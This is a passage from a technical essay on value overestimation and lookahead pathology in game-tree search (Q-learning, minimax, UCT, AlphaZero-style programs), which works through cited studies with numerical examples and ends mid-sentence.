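The calculations above treat the errors as random, but a trained network is a fixed function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a version of the result that doesn't assume randomness. If m moves have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C > 0, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For four moves with a root-mean-square error of 0.2, that is at least 0.115.

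"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" illustrates this overestimation with ten equally good actions, fitting a polynomial for each one to exact values at a few sampled states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. More flexible polynomials matched all the samples but had larger errors between them, which made the overestimation worse.

The same paper tested DQN, a program that combines Q-learning with a deep network, on Atari games. Its value estimates consistently ended up higher than the returns it obtained, and in two games with extreme overestimation, its scores fell when the overestimation began. Using a second set of network weights to value the chosen action reduced the overestimation and made learning much more stable. This is good evidence that the bias harmed training.

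### How the bias grows in a search tree

A search that returns the best score among its leaves takes a maximum over many more estimates than a single comparison of moves does. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the consequences for a program that adds an exhaustive search to an already trained policy. The search looks d moves ahead, with A actions available in each state. For each line, it adds the discounted rewards to γ^d times the network's estimate at the end, then plays the first move of the line with the highest total.

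Most of the states in the network's training data come from following the trained policy, so Hallak and colleagues assume that the value estimates are less accurate after a first move the policy would not choose. They model the errors as independent and normal with mean zero, with standard deviation σ_o at leaves below the policy's own move and a larger standard deviation σ_e at all other leaves. They also assume that the rewards along a line and the true value at its end depend only on the starting state and on whether the first move was the policy's. Within each group, the estimated returns of different lines therefore differ only because of noise, which they describe as the worst case.

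Of the A^d leaves, A^(d−1) lie below the policy's move and A^d − A^(d−1) below the others. The highest of n independent standard normal errors averages roughly √(2 log n) − ½, where log is the natural logarithm. For the policy's move, this gives an expected inflation of

σ_o (√(2(d − 1) log A) − ½).

For the other moves, Hallak and colleagues round the number of leaves up to A^d, which gives

σ_e (√(2d log A) − ½).

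Subtracting the two gives the bias gap, the extra inflation of the best-looking alternative to the policy's move:

√(2 log A) (σ_e√d − σ_o√(d − 1)) − (σ_e − σ_o)/2.

The search multiplies leaf estimates by γ^d, so the gap in the final scores is γ^d times this amount.

With A = 4, d = 3, σ_e = 0.2 and σ_o = 0.1, there are 16 leaves below the policy's move and 48 below the other three. The formula gives an inflation of 0.19 for the policy's move and 0.48 for the best alternative, a gap of 0.29, or 0.28 after discounting with γ = 0.99. The formula is slightly too high here. The expected maxima of 16 and 48 standard normal errors are about 1.77 and 2.23, which give a gap of 0.27 before discounting, rather than 0.29. If σ were 0.2 for all leaves, the formula would still give a gap of 0.11, only because the alternatives have more leaves between them.

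Now suppose that the policy's move leads to positions worth 0.30 and the alternatives to positions worth 0.10, with no rewards on the way. Before discounting, the search's scores average 0.49 for the policy's move and 0.58 for the highest-scoring alternative, so the search will usually abandon the better move. If both scores were inflated by 0.48, they would average 0.78 and 0.58, and the better move would usually stay ahead. Van Hasselt and colleagues observe more generally that overestimating all learned values equally leaves the order of the actions intact, but that in practice the errors differ between states and actions.

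The gap grows with search depth in proportion to √(d log A), while γ^d shrinks exponentially. Hallak and colleagues conclude that discounting eventually outweighs this growth. With γ = 0.99 and the numbers above, however, the discounted gap keeps growing until a depth of about 50, where an exhaustive search would have around 10³⁰ leaves. Their corrected search, tested on Atari games, subtracts the discounted gap from the score of every move except the policy's.

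Independent errors are the least realistic assumption for a neural network. At the opposite extreme, all leaves below the same first move share one error, so the three alternatives supply only three different errors. The best alternative is then overrated by 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 on average, and the policy's move is not overrated on average, so the gap is 0.17 at every depth. Shared errors stop the bias from growing with the number of leaves, but mean backup would leave the same gap.

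Assuming normal errors is also a simplification. A score between −1 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 2, so the inflation has a limit, unlike in the formula. The maximum is also less biased if the leaves' true values differ by more than the noise, as in Smith and Winkler's table.

### What changes under PUCT

AlphaZero's search visits leaves selectively and averages their values, so the bias-gap formula, which assumes that every leaf at a fixed depth is visited and the maximum is backed up, doesn't apply to it directly. If a move's visits were spread evenly over all the leaves below it, independent errors would average to about zero and the move would not be overrated. But PUCT gives more visits to lines with high scores, so some overrating remains. As in the earlier example of the 100 continuations, further visits reduce this overrating unless the positions below share the error.

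The policy head's priors also reduce the bias. A move with a low prior gets few visits, so the search evaluates only a few of the noisy leaves below it and has fewer chances to find one with a very high score. A flat or badly trained prior provides little of this protection.

At the root, the program still compares averages that contain errors. Suppose ten equally good moves each have 800 visits and leaf errors with σ = 0.2, as in the previous section. The highest of the ten averages is then too high by about 0.01 if all the errors are independent. This rises to about 0.17 if errors below the same move have a correlation of 0.3 and errors below different moves are uncorrelated. Choosing the most-visited move gives limited protection, because the averages determine most of the visits in a long search.

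### How the opponent's choices offset the inflation

Hallak and colleagues' formula describes a single decision-maker who takes a maximum at every level. In a two-player game, the opponent's choices bias the result in the other direction. The two biases don't cancel completely, because each choice also narrows the spread of the values it passes up. Consider the simple case that Jones analysed, with two moves per position, true values of zero and standard normal noise in the leaves. In a two-level search, the opponent's choice between two replies lowers the value of each root move to about −0.56 on average. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.83, so the root player's choice between two such moves raises the value by only 0.47. The result is about −0.10. (Jones's figures, quoted earlier, are from the side of the player who moves last before the leaves, which in a two-level search is the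 opponent. This is why they are all positive.)

The offset can also remove much of the bias gap. Suppose the opponent chooses at the second level of a two-level search, with the same numbers as in the worked example. Choosing the best-looking reply lowers the average score of the policy's move by 0.10 and that of each alternative by 0.21, since the alternatives have noisier leaves. The root player's pick among the three alternatives then recovers about 0.12, so the gap is less than 0.02, compared with 0.22 if one player made both choices. With three levels, the root player makes the last choice again, and the gap is about 0.11 instead of 0.27. An opponent therefore makes noisy moves look less attractive, and the size of the effect depends on who moves last.

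Even a bias that is the same for all moves in a position can affect the decision one level up. Jones notes that inflation occurs in real games when a position has several moves of nearly equal value, so a search overrates such positions relative to those with a single good move. This may be harmless or even useful, because a player with several good moves is less likely to go wrong. In other games, errors in the leaf values make deeper minimax search less accurate, which is called minimax pathology.

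### A guarantee that improves with depth

A standard result in reinforcement learning supports the opposite conclusion, that deeper search makes a bad evaluator less harmful. Suppose the evaluator's errors are at most ε and a single decision-maker looks one step ahead. The estimate for the chosen move may be too high by up to γε, and the estimate for the best move too low by up to γε, so one decision loses at most 2γε. Each later decision can lose as much again, discounted by γ per step, so the total loss compared with perfect play is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) states this bound for a one-step greedy policy.

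Now let the program search H steps ahead exhaustively. Backing up the leaf values through H − 1 levels multiplies the largest possible error by γ each time, leaving at most γ^(H−1)ε. With this in place of ε, the bound becomes

2γ^H ε/(1 − γ).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Bertsekas with a bound that has the same γ^H factor. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the maximum loss falls from 1.8 with one step of lookahead to 0.70 with ten and 0.01 with fifty. With γ = 0.99, it falls only from 19.8 with one step to 12.1 with fifty.

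This is consistent with the bias-gap formula, which bounds the loss for the worst evaluator with errors up to ε. A particular program's loss can rise with depth while staying below that bound. In the example above, the trained policy played the better move without any search, and a three-step search lost 0.20 in leaf value. With γ = 0.99, the bound is far larger than that.

The bound also requires a search that finds the best H-step plan. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a version with extra terms for an imperfect plan and for errors in a learned model of the environment. As restated in *TD-M(PC)²*, this version multiplies only the evaluator's error by γ^H. A program that searches selectively, as AlphaZero does, has no guarantee that its planning errors shrink with depth.

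Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, explains the benefit of lookahead differently, using Newton's method. The true values solve the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Newton's method replaces an equation's curve with its tangent at the current guess and solves the resulting simpler equation. Bertsekas shows that the policy from one-step lookahead has exactly the value that one Newton step produces from the evaluator's guess. Once the guess is close enough, the error after a Newton step is proportional to a higher power of the error before it, which is the square in his main example.

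That example is a control problem in which a program steers a number x towards zero. Each step costs x² + u², where u is the adjustment, and the next state is x + u. The lowest possible total cost is 1.618x². Suppose an evaluator estimates it as 3x², an error of 1.38x². One-step lookahead with this estimate produces a policy whose total cost is 1.667x², only 0.05x² above the minimum. With two-step lookahead, the difference is 0.001x².

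But a bad enough guess can make one-step lookahead useless. If the evaluator gives every state a cost of zero, the program never adjusts x and the total cost is infinite. Two steps of lookahead are enough to bring the total cost back to 1.667x². Bertsekas claims that, in general, longer lookahead widens the range of evaluators from which the Newton step works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that only one level of the search acts as a Newton step. The other levels are ordinary backups, each reducing the error by a factor of γ.

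Bertsekas goes further for problems with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, showing that with long enough lookahead the policy is optimal however bad the evaluator is. This follows from the bound on a single decision. The program can prefer a worse move only if the difference in value is at most 2γ^H ε, and for large enough H this is smaller than the smallest difference between a best move and any worse one. The necessary depth may be far beyond any practical search.

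He regards long lookahead as the main source of AlphaZero's strength and thinks the trained network probably contributes less. AlphaGo Zero's large rating gain from search is consistent with this. However, his analysis assumes that the search optimises exactly over the whole lookahead tree. AlphaZero instead averages the results of a selective search, and his theorem does not show that averaging has the same effect.

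The guarantee fails in chess and Go because they have no discounting, not because they have an opponent. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) proves that in discounted two-player games, the value error shrinks by a factor of γ^D with search depth D, apart from new errors made in searching and training. Without discounting, γ = 1, so the bound's denominator, 1 − γ, is zero and the bound is infinite at every depth, even though a loss can never exceed 2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The numerator also stops shrinking, because γ^H is always 1.

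A problem of fixed length has a finite bound even without discounting. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) considers a single decision-maker with T steps to play. The decision-maker computes values backwards from the end, h steps at a time, with an error of at most ε in each update. A policy that searches h steps ahead using these values loses at most 2Tε/h. For T = 80 and h = 4, the bound is 40ε, which is informative only if ε is below 0.05. Even if AlphaZero's training fitted this scheme, a network that scored a single lost position as nearly won would have an ε close to 2.

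## Games in which more search gives worse decisions

Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found families of games in which searching deeper leads to worse play. This is a stronger result than a bound too weak to guarantee good play, which doesn't prove that deeper search does harm. They studied minimax search to a fixed depth, counted in plies (one ply is one move by one player), with an evaluator that is usually right. In these games, searching deeper tends to make the program's choice less reliable, until the search is deep enough to reach the end of the game. This effect is called minimax pathology, and it is the best-known form of lookahead pathology, in which more search of any kind leads to worse decisions.

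### How minimax amplifies independent errors

*The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) reprints an analysis Beal published in 1980. The analysis assumes that every position is either won or lost for the player to move and has the same number of moves, b. The evaluator labels each position as won or lost, with the same small chance of error at every position, and its errors are independent. Beal also keeps the share of lost positions, ℓ, equal at every level of the tree. A position is lost if all its moves lead to positions won for the opponent, so ℓ must satisfy (1 − ℓ)^b = ℓ. With two moves per position, ℓ is 0.382 and the player to move wins with probability 0.618.

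Suppose the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time and the program searches one ply. There are three cases:

- In 38.2% of positions, both moves lose. The search is wrong if it mislabels either of the two resulting positions, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%.
- In 47.2%, one move wins. The search is wrong if it mislabels the position after the winning move and labels the other correctly, a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%.
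- In 14.6%, both moves win. The search must mislabel both resulting positions to be wrong, which has a probability of 1%.

The weighted average error rate is 11.7%, so a one-ply search is less reliable than the evaluator on its own. For the second ply, the same calculation starts with error rates of 19% for lost positions and 7.1% for won ones, and gives an average of 14.1%. The table shows the results for deeper searches. Its last column gives the chance of picking the right move when one move wins and the other loses. The program searches the position after each move to the given depth, and if both positions get the same label, it guesses.

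| Plies | Wrong labels | Positions labelled as lost | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 40.6% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 35.3% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 41.8% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 43.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 32.2% | 51.3% | 69.2% |
| 16 | 58.9% | 92.7% | 51.2% |

The third column explains the decline. The evaluator labels 40.6% of positions lost, slightly more than the true 38.2%. Each ply of minimax changes the share labeled lost from x to (1 − x)², which moves it further from 38.2%, alternately above and below. After 16 plies, the search labels almost every position lost. Both moves then usually get the same label, so the program has to guess.

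Search raises the error rate only at positions where every move loses. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) concludes that every interesting game therefore has some local pathology, because a game without such positions would always have the same winner. Whether the whole game is pathological depends on how these losing positions combine with the others, where search reduces the error.

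More moves per position make the amplification worse. In Beal's model, one ply multiplies a small error rate by about bℓ/(1 − ℓ), which is 1.24 for two moves, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty.

Nau proved a more general result in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980). In Nau's trees, each position that offers a real choice has m right moves and n wrong ones. The evaluator may use any finite number of different scores, provided its errors are independent and have the same distribution everywhere. For all but finitely many combinations of m and n, and almost every error distribution, the probability of a right decision tends to m/(m + n) as the search gets deeper, which is the probability for a move picked at random. This again happens because all the moves increasingly receive the same score.

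### Pearl's game

Nau next found pathology in a game that Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search. Each square on the board starts with a random value of 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and keeps one half, then the other cuts that half horizontally, and so on until one square remains. If it is a 1, the player who moved last wins. An obvious evaluator counts the 1s left on the board.

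*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) compares this game with an "incremental" version that has the same moves and evaluator. In the incremental version, each branch of the game tree has a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square is a 1 if the values of the branches leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to have similar prospects. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions 14 moves before the end, in positions where one move wins and the other loses. Nau calculated the figures for Pearl's game exactly and used 3,200 simulated games for the incremental version.

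| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1 | 87.7 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 92.2 |
| 7 | 56.7 | 95.4 |
| 10 | 54.2 | 97.3 |
| 12 | 50.1 | 98.1 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 |

The decline in Pearl's game is surprising because the evaluator becomes much more accurate near the end of the game. A 12-ply search scores positions two moves before the end. If a player chose directly between two such positions, one won and one lost, the count of 1s would identify the won position 94.7% of the time. But after minimax passes these scores up the tree, the decision at the root is no better than a random choice.

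In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983), Nau varied the number of moves per position. In Pearl's game, seven moves from the end, searching five plies instead of one raised accuracy from 76.2% to 81.1% with two moves per position, but lowered it from 59.4% to 53.8% with five moves per position. The incremental games showed no pathology at any size tested. Nau also proved that pathology must appear once the number of moves per position is large enough, if the evaluator has some chance of giving any position its top score and this chance depends only to a limited extent on the scores of other positions. Pearl's game was pathological with the counting evaluator even though it doesn't meet the first condition, since a lost position can never get the top score.

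The same paper summarises Pearl's 1983 analysis. For one class of games and a wide range of evaluators, the evaluator's error must fall by more than half with each additional ply to prevent pathology, so a modest improvement towards the end of the game is not enough. Pearl also found that pathology disappears if some lines end early, at random points in the tree. A search that reaches one of these endings gets an exact result instead of an estimate.

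### Why chess programs improve with depth

Chess programs had long grown stronger by searching deeper. The most widely accepted explanation is that nearby positions in chess have similar values. A player who is a rook ahead is usually still winning after most moves by either side, so a search rarely depends on a single position being labeled correctly.

In 1982, Beal added this property to the original model by taking some of the groups of positions that share a parent and giving every position in the group the same value. The rest of the tree stayed random. With 16 moves per position, search starts to help when these uniform groups make up about 30% of all groups. Beal compared the model with the chess ending of king and pawn against king, for which the exact result of every position was known. In 77% to 86% of positions, depending on the pawn's file, all moves led to the same result, compared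 with about 25% if the results had been random. This corresponds to a model in which at least 70% of groups are uniform, and at that level search helps for any number of moves per position.

Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* explains the absence of the pathology without relying on similarity between neighbours. In a 2005 model, Luštrek, Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams replaced Beal's wins and losses with real numbers and added normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation at every depth, and the pathology disappeared. Positions near an even root are also close to even, but deeper positions can be clearly won or lost, and noise is less likely to make a clear win look like a loss. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives the wrong sign 31% of the time if the true value is 0.1, but only 0.6% of the time if it is 0.5.

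Luštrek also found that the pathology can return when the evaluator uses only a few different scores. Taking maxima and minima removes high and low scores from the tree, so if there are few scores at the start, only two may remain after several plies, as in Beal's model. This takes fewer plies when each position has more moves. An evaluator with hundreds of distinct scores is less vulnerable because it can still rank two moves that are both probably winning.

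This explanation is in some tension with Nau's report that experts on chess programs did not think their evaluators became more accurate towards the end of a game, and that these evaluators were notoriously poor in endgames. However, Luštrek's model only requires the evaluator to mistake fewer wins for losses at greater depths. If positions become more decisive with depth, this can happen even when the evaluator's errors stay the same size or grow somewhat.

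Deeper search can also make values less accurate but decisions more accurate. Zuckerman and colleagues describe an experiment by Aleksander Sadikov and others that found this in the ending of king and rook against king. It happened because the bias was similar for all the positions at the edge of the search, so it mostly cancelled between competing moves and left their order mostly intact.

If these explanations are right, pathology should appear in real games when neighbouring positions differ sharply, the evaluator has few distinct scores or there are many moves. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, tested all three factors in synthetic trees and then in two chess endgames, a modified version of the African board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a single player slides numbered tiles into order. The games showed the same trends as the synthetic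 trees, and all three contained pathological situations. Zuckerman and colleagues report that, in these experiments, deeper search made decisions worse in 5.5% to 9.2% of the chess positions, although it helped on average. In the 8-puzzle, 19.7% of positions were pathological. The modified kalah was pathological throughout if it had enough moves per position, but the experimenters had fixed the length of the game, allowed moves from empty pits and removed the extra turns.

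Search can improve chess play even when the evaluator is very poor. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, a minimax program evaluated each leaf by the result of a single random game. When it searched six plies, it scored 66% against the same program searching two. Some of this gain may come from finding checkmates, which the program evaluated exactly. Beal mentions an experiment in which minimax produced useful evaluations from completely random leaf scores. A plausible reason is the inflation described in the previous section, which makes the search prefer positions where its own side has more moves.

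*Learning to Play* (2026), a more recent textbook on reinforcement learning in games, also says that pathology is uncommon in practice, although it warns that minimax tends to enlarge errors in the evaluator. *PureTD* (2026) trained a neural network to play backgammon without search, then tested it with search. The network's error rating fell from 0.80 without search to 0.40 with one ply and 0.29 with two, so the second ply helped much less than the first. These ratings depend on the judgement of another program, XG, and backgammon is a favourable case because a search has to average over the possible dice rolls.

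Pathology also occurs in problems without an opponent. Luštrek found it to be common but mild in path-finding on maps from commercial computer games. One cause was that the program searched again only after taking as many steps as its search depth, so a program with a shallower search replanned more often, which partly made up for looking less far ahead. Comparing search depths can therefore be misleading if something else changes along with the depth.

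### Critical win-loss games

Most of this research concerned minimax, and in 2018 Zuckerman and colleagues still listed pathology in Monte Carlo tree search as an open question. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied this question using UCT in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022; a shorter version appeared at a planning conference in 2024). They needed games that were far too large to search completely but in which they would always know the right move. Pearl's game is unsuitable because a program can only find out who is winning by working backwards from the final squares.

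The critical win-loss games are built from the root down, and the winner of each position is known from the start. If the player to move is losing, every move leaves the opponent winning. If the player to move is winning, the generator picks one move at random to preserve the win. Each of the other moves loses with probability κ, the critical rate, and otherwise preserves the win. At κ = 0 every move from a winning position preserves the win, and at κ = 1 only one does. The rules are the same for both players. The generator creates a position only when the search reaches it, so even a game of a billion moves fits in memory.

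With b moves per position, the average share of winning moves in a won position is

r = 1 − κ(1 − 1/b).

Starting from a root that is won for the player to move, the expected share of positions won for that same player after 2d plies is

f(2d) = r^(2d) + (1 − r^(2d))/(1 + r),

and after one more ply it is r times this. (Nguyen and Ramanujan print 2d + 2 as the last exponent, but their own recurrence gives 2d, and only this makes the share at the root equal to 1.) For κ = 1 and b = 10, the share goes from 1 to 0.1, 0.91 and 0.091, and then settles into alternating between about 0.909 and 0.091.

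The starting position matters less with depth. The share of positions won for the root player is 1 immediately after a winning move and 0 immediately after a losing one. Each further ply multiplies this difference by r. With ten moves per position, r is 0.1 at κ = 1, 0.19 at κ = 0.9 and 0.55 at κ = 0.5, so five plies further down the difference is 0.001, 0.02 and 5 percentage points, respectively. If κ is high, an average over many deep positions therefore contains almost no information about the first move.

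### A failure with perfect leaf scores

Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem relies on this loss of information. At κ = 1, UCT with a budget of N visits is pathological if its exploration constant is at least √(N³/(2 log N)), even if every leaf is scored with its exact value. With such a large constant, the bonus for a less-visited move outweighs any difference between the averages, which lie between 0 and 1, so UCT visits all moves almost equally and builds its tree level by level. Most of the leaves are at the deepest levels, where winning and losing moves have nearly the same share of won positions. Mean backup averages all the leaf scores, so the exact scores of the first few positions hardly affect the result.

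The right move keeps a tiny lead. At κ = 1, every complete level below it contains exactly one more position won for the root player than the same level below a wrong move. With ten moves per position, four complete levels contain 1,111 positions, so the right move leads by only 4 wins in 1,111. Unequal sampling of the next level can easily reverse this lead. The proof relies on the two moves' shares of won positions becoming equal in the limit, and treats the choice between the moves as a guess from then on.

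The constant in the theorem is far larger than any a real program would use. It is about 330 for 100 visits and 233,000 for 10,000 visits, whereas the chess experiments in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* used 0.4. The theorem therefore shows that averaging can destroy correct information, but not that this happens with ordinary settings. Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiments found pathology with much smaller constants than the theorem's.

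Another reason UCT can explore widely in these games is that every move in a lost position is equally bad, so the search has no best move to concentrate on. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* describes how the losing side keeps switching moves in search of something better. In a single-player game, the search can settle on one good line, but in a two-player game it has to show that the line works against each reply.

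### Decision accuracy and search budget

For the main experiment, Nguyen and Ramanujan used games 50 plies deep in which the player to move at the root was winning. They tested two critical rates (0.9 and 1), three branching factors, two sources of leaf scores and five exploration constants. For each combination, they generated 500 games and ran UCT with budgets of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations. UCT then played the move with the highest average, not the most visited one.

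They produced the leaf scores from evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. They collected about 100,000 chess positions for each of two ways of playing the first ten plies: making random moves, and choosing at random from Stockfish's three best moves after a 10-ply search. They treated the sign of the score from a 20-ply search as each position's true result, and made separate histograms of Stockfish's evaluations without search for won and lost positions. To score a position in the synthetic game, they drew a number at random from the histogram for its true result. The two histograms overlap considerably, especially for positions from strong play, so a leaf score only weakly indicates who is winning.

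Nguyen and Ramanujan divided the share of correct decisions at each budget by the share at 10 iterations. For example, if UCT chose correctly in 80% of games with 10 iterations and 60% with 10,000, this index would be 0.75. An index below 1 means the extra search made decisions worse.

At κ = 1, UCT was pathological with every exploration constant, number of moves and source of leaf scores tested, including scores based on the Othello program Edax, and in games of both 200 and 2,000 plies. At κ = 0.9, the pathology was clearest with many moves per position and wide exploration. At κ = 0.5, it was almost absent. In a separate test with exact leaf scores and games a billion plies deep, UCT was pathological only when it explored widely. In the main experiment at κ = 1, it was also pathological with less exploration, so imperfect leaf scores seem to have made it more prone to the pathology.

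This is consistent with the proof that UCT eventually finds the best move. Even with only two moves per position, a 50-ply game has about 10¹⁵ final positions, so 100,000 iterations can reach only a tiny fraction of them. More search can therefore reduce accuracy over the whole range of iterations that a program can practically run, even if accuracy would recover with vastly more.

Alpha-beta search was also pathological in these games, particularly with critical rates of 0.7 or more and many moves per position, so mean backup is not the only cause. Both kinds of search have difficulty when neighbouring positions have very different values, as the similarity explanation predicts. But the Stockfish scores took many distinct values, which earlier work on minimax suggests should have protected the search. Nguyen and Ramanujan suggest that the shape of the error distribution matters as well as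 the number of distinct scores.

UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's game, where minimax clearly fails. Its accuracy stayed about the same or improved with more search. Nguyen and Ramanujan conclude that UCT fails in this way only in larger games with a more intricate structure. But the trees they tested had to be small, with either 20 plies and two moves per position (about a million final positions) or 8 plies and five moves per position (about 390,000). A search of 100,000 iterations can reach many exact results in trees of this size, and exact results also prevent the pathology in minimax.

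### Critical rates and shallow traps in chess

Nguyen and Ramanujan measured critical rates in chess to see whether their synthetic games resemble a real one. They took about 20,000 positions from each type of play, 10 and 36 plies into the game. If a 20-ply Stockfish search favoured the player to move, they searched the position after each legal move to a depth of 19 plies. The critical rate was the number of moves that changed the sign of the evaluation, divided by one less than the number of legal moves.

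Between 40% and 50% of the positions had a rate above 0.9, the range in which UCT had trouble. By 36 plies, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9. Nguyen and Ramanujan argue that chess therefore contains two kinds of subgame, and that a fixed critical rate is a reasonable model for each.

But the measurement probably exaggerates how many chess moves are decisive. It uses only the sign of the evaluation and has no category for draws. If Stockfish rates White slightly ahead and most moves would put Black ahead by an equally small margin, the position has a very high critical rate, even though perfect play might lead to a draw after any of those moves. This is especially likely after ten plies of strong play, when the game is often nearly even. The synthetic games also keep the same high rate at every depth, whereas a real winning position can become easy to play after one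 precise move.

Tactical traps are more direct evidence that a single move matters in chess. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) define a shallow trap as a position in which a wrong move gives the opponent a forced win within a few moves. They found such traps often in chess, even in grandmaster games, and consider them unlikely in Go. In their chess tests, minimax identified the traps but UCT did not, and UCT spent much of its time on far deeper lines. The forced win may depend on one reply out of about thirty, and at first the many harmless replies outweigh that reply in the average.

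*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* also counts "soft traps", in which the opponent gains a large advantage without necessarily winning at once. Of 50 grandmaster games, 52% contained at least one position where minimax searches of two and eight plies gave significantly different values for the best move. In one example, Black is in check and a two-ply search chooses to move the king into the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps Black's rook, and Black eventually has to give up queen and rook for White's queen. An eight-ply search finds the pawn move that prevents this.

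The same paper tested whether a better evaluator would solve UCT's problems in chess. When GNU Chess's evaluation function replaced random games, UCT with 1,000 iterations scored 96.5% against the random-game version with 10,000. Yet even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same function. This suggests that much of UCT's weakness came from the structure of chess. AlphaZero's later success shows that tree search with averaging can overcome this problem, but AlphaZero also had a trained policy network, which the UCT programs in these experiments lacked, to direct visits to the critical replies.

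Early endings have opposite effects on minimax and UCT. In Pearl's analysis, they prevent minimax pathology because a fixed-depth search reaches every ending within its depth and backs up the exact result. UCT may visit the same ending too rarely for it to change the average, and so fall into a shallow trap. This differs from lookahead pathology because a larger search budget may improve the decision, whereas in a critical win-loss game UCT can choose well at first and then get worse as it searches more.

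### What randomly drawn scores leave out

The experiments on critical win-loss games do not test a trained network. Nguyen and Ramanujan ran Stockfish with its neural network switched off, so their histograms describe a hand-written evaluation function. A greater limitation is that they drew each score independently, given the position's true result. Two positions one move apart therefore get unrelated errors, even when a real evaluator would misjudge both for the same reason.

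Drawing each position's error independently leaves out errors that positions share, so it can make the evaluator look better than a trained one. With κ = 1 and ten moves per position, the difference between the right and wrong moves falls to 0.1 after one more ply. If a network overrated every position below a losing move by 0.1, an average over even deeper positions would favour that move.

A trained network could also do better than the random draws. Errors common to both moves would cancel, and the network may recognise features of a position that last for many moves, whereas a random draw gives information only about the current result. The histograms cannot show which of these effects is larger in a particular game.

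Random draws also do not produce whole regions of overrated positions for the search to explore, whereas a trained network does so when it overrates many similar positions. The score of a synthetic position depends only on who is winning, not on whether the win is easy or requires a single difficult move, or on how closely the position resembles the network's training games.

For these reasons, the critical rate at which UCT failed in the synthetic games can't serve as a threshold for AlphaZero or KataGo. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring decision accuracy at a range of search budgets in the actual application before relying on a larger search. This requires positions whose right moves are known, and combining their results into a single curve can be misleading. In the chess endgames studied in 2010, deeper search improved decisions on average but made them worse in one position out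 of every 11 to 18.

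## Checking trained programs against known correct answers

Computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position in some small games and in the endings of some larger ones. Researchers can use these solutions to test trained networks and to measure network error and search error separately. They can compare the network's score with the true value, then check which move the program picks without search, with 100 visits and with 1,000. Matches between programs don't provide this information, because both players may make the same mistakes. John Romein and Henri Bal's solution of the board game awari showed that two leading programs, which people had thought almost perfect, played a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases (recounted in Husna and Müller, 2025, *Analysing KATAGO*).

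*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* reports both value error and regret, which is the true value of the best move minus that of the chosen move. It includes regret because a bias common to all moves doesn't change their ranking.

### Wrong values behind perfect play

Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style programs on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it and Connect Four. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check every legal position. The program, which used 25 simulations per move in training, quickly learned to draw against a perfect opponent. Yet in about 4% of all positions, its value head scored a won position below -0.73 or a lost one above 0.73. (This assumes that the published errors are squared, as their apparent maximum of 4 indicates.)

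A program can play perfectly despite such errors if its good moves keep it away from the positions it evaluates incorrectly. In some of these positions, the policy head also picked the winning move even though the value head predicted a loss. In a game of at most nine moves, a search also soon reaches finished games, where the results are exact.

These errors were largest in positions seldom seen in training, which make up most of the positions in a larger game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) finds that positions in AlphaZero's training games of Connect Four and Pentago follow Zipf's law. The frequency of the position ranked r is proportional to 1/r^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1. At α = 1, the 10,000th most common position appears 1/10,000 as often as the most common one.

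Grupen and colleagues also measured how far the policy and value outputs contradict each other. They turn the value head's scores into a second policy,

π_v(a) = e^(v(a)) / Σ_b e^(v(b)),

where v(a) is the score of the position after move a, for the player making the move. Misalignment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this policy from the search's visit shares π_p:

D = Σ_a π_p(a) log [π_p(a)/π_v(a)].

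Suppose one of seven moves wins, the other six lose, and all the visits go to the winning move. If the value head gives the wrong sign for every move, D is 3.81. But even if it scores every move perfectly, D is 0.59, because scores between -1 and 1 can't produce a very concentrated policy. If all seven moves win and the search settles on one of them, D is 1.95 although nothing is wrong. D therefore reflects both how much the value head contradicts the search and how concentrated the visits are. This may explain why a version trained from random starting positions had very accurate values but high misalignment.

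To reduce both problems, Grupen and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The program chose some of its self-play moves from π_v instead of the visit counts. For each position, it also added to the training data whichever rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy had a score that differed most from the original's. In tic-tac-toe, the share of positions with very large errors fell from about 4% to 0.6%, and misalignment fell by about half.

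For the larger games, they looked for badly judged positions by making AlphaZero play the move its search liked least, over 100,000 games. They kept the endgame positions with a squared error above 1. On these, the new training had the following effect:

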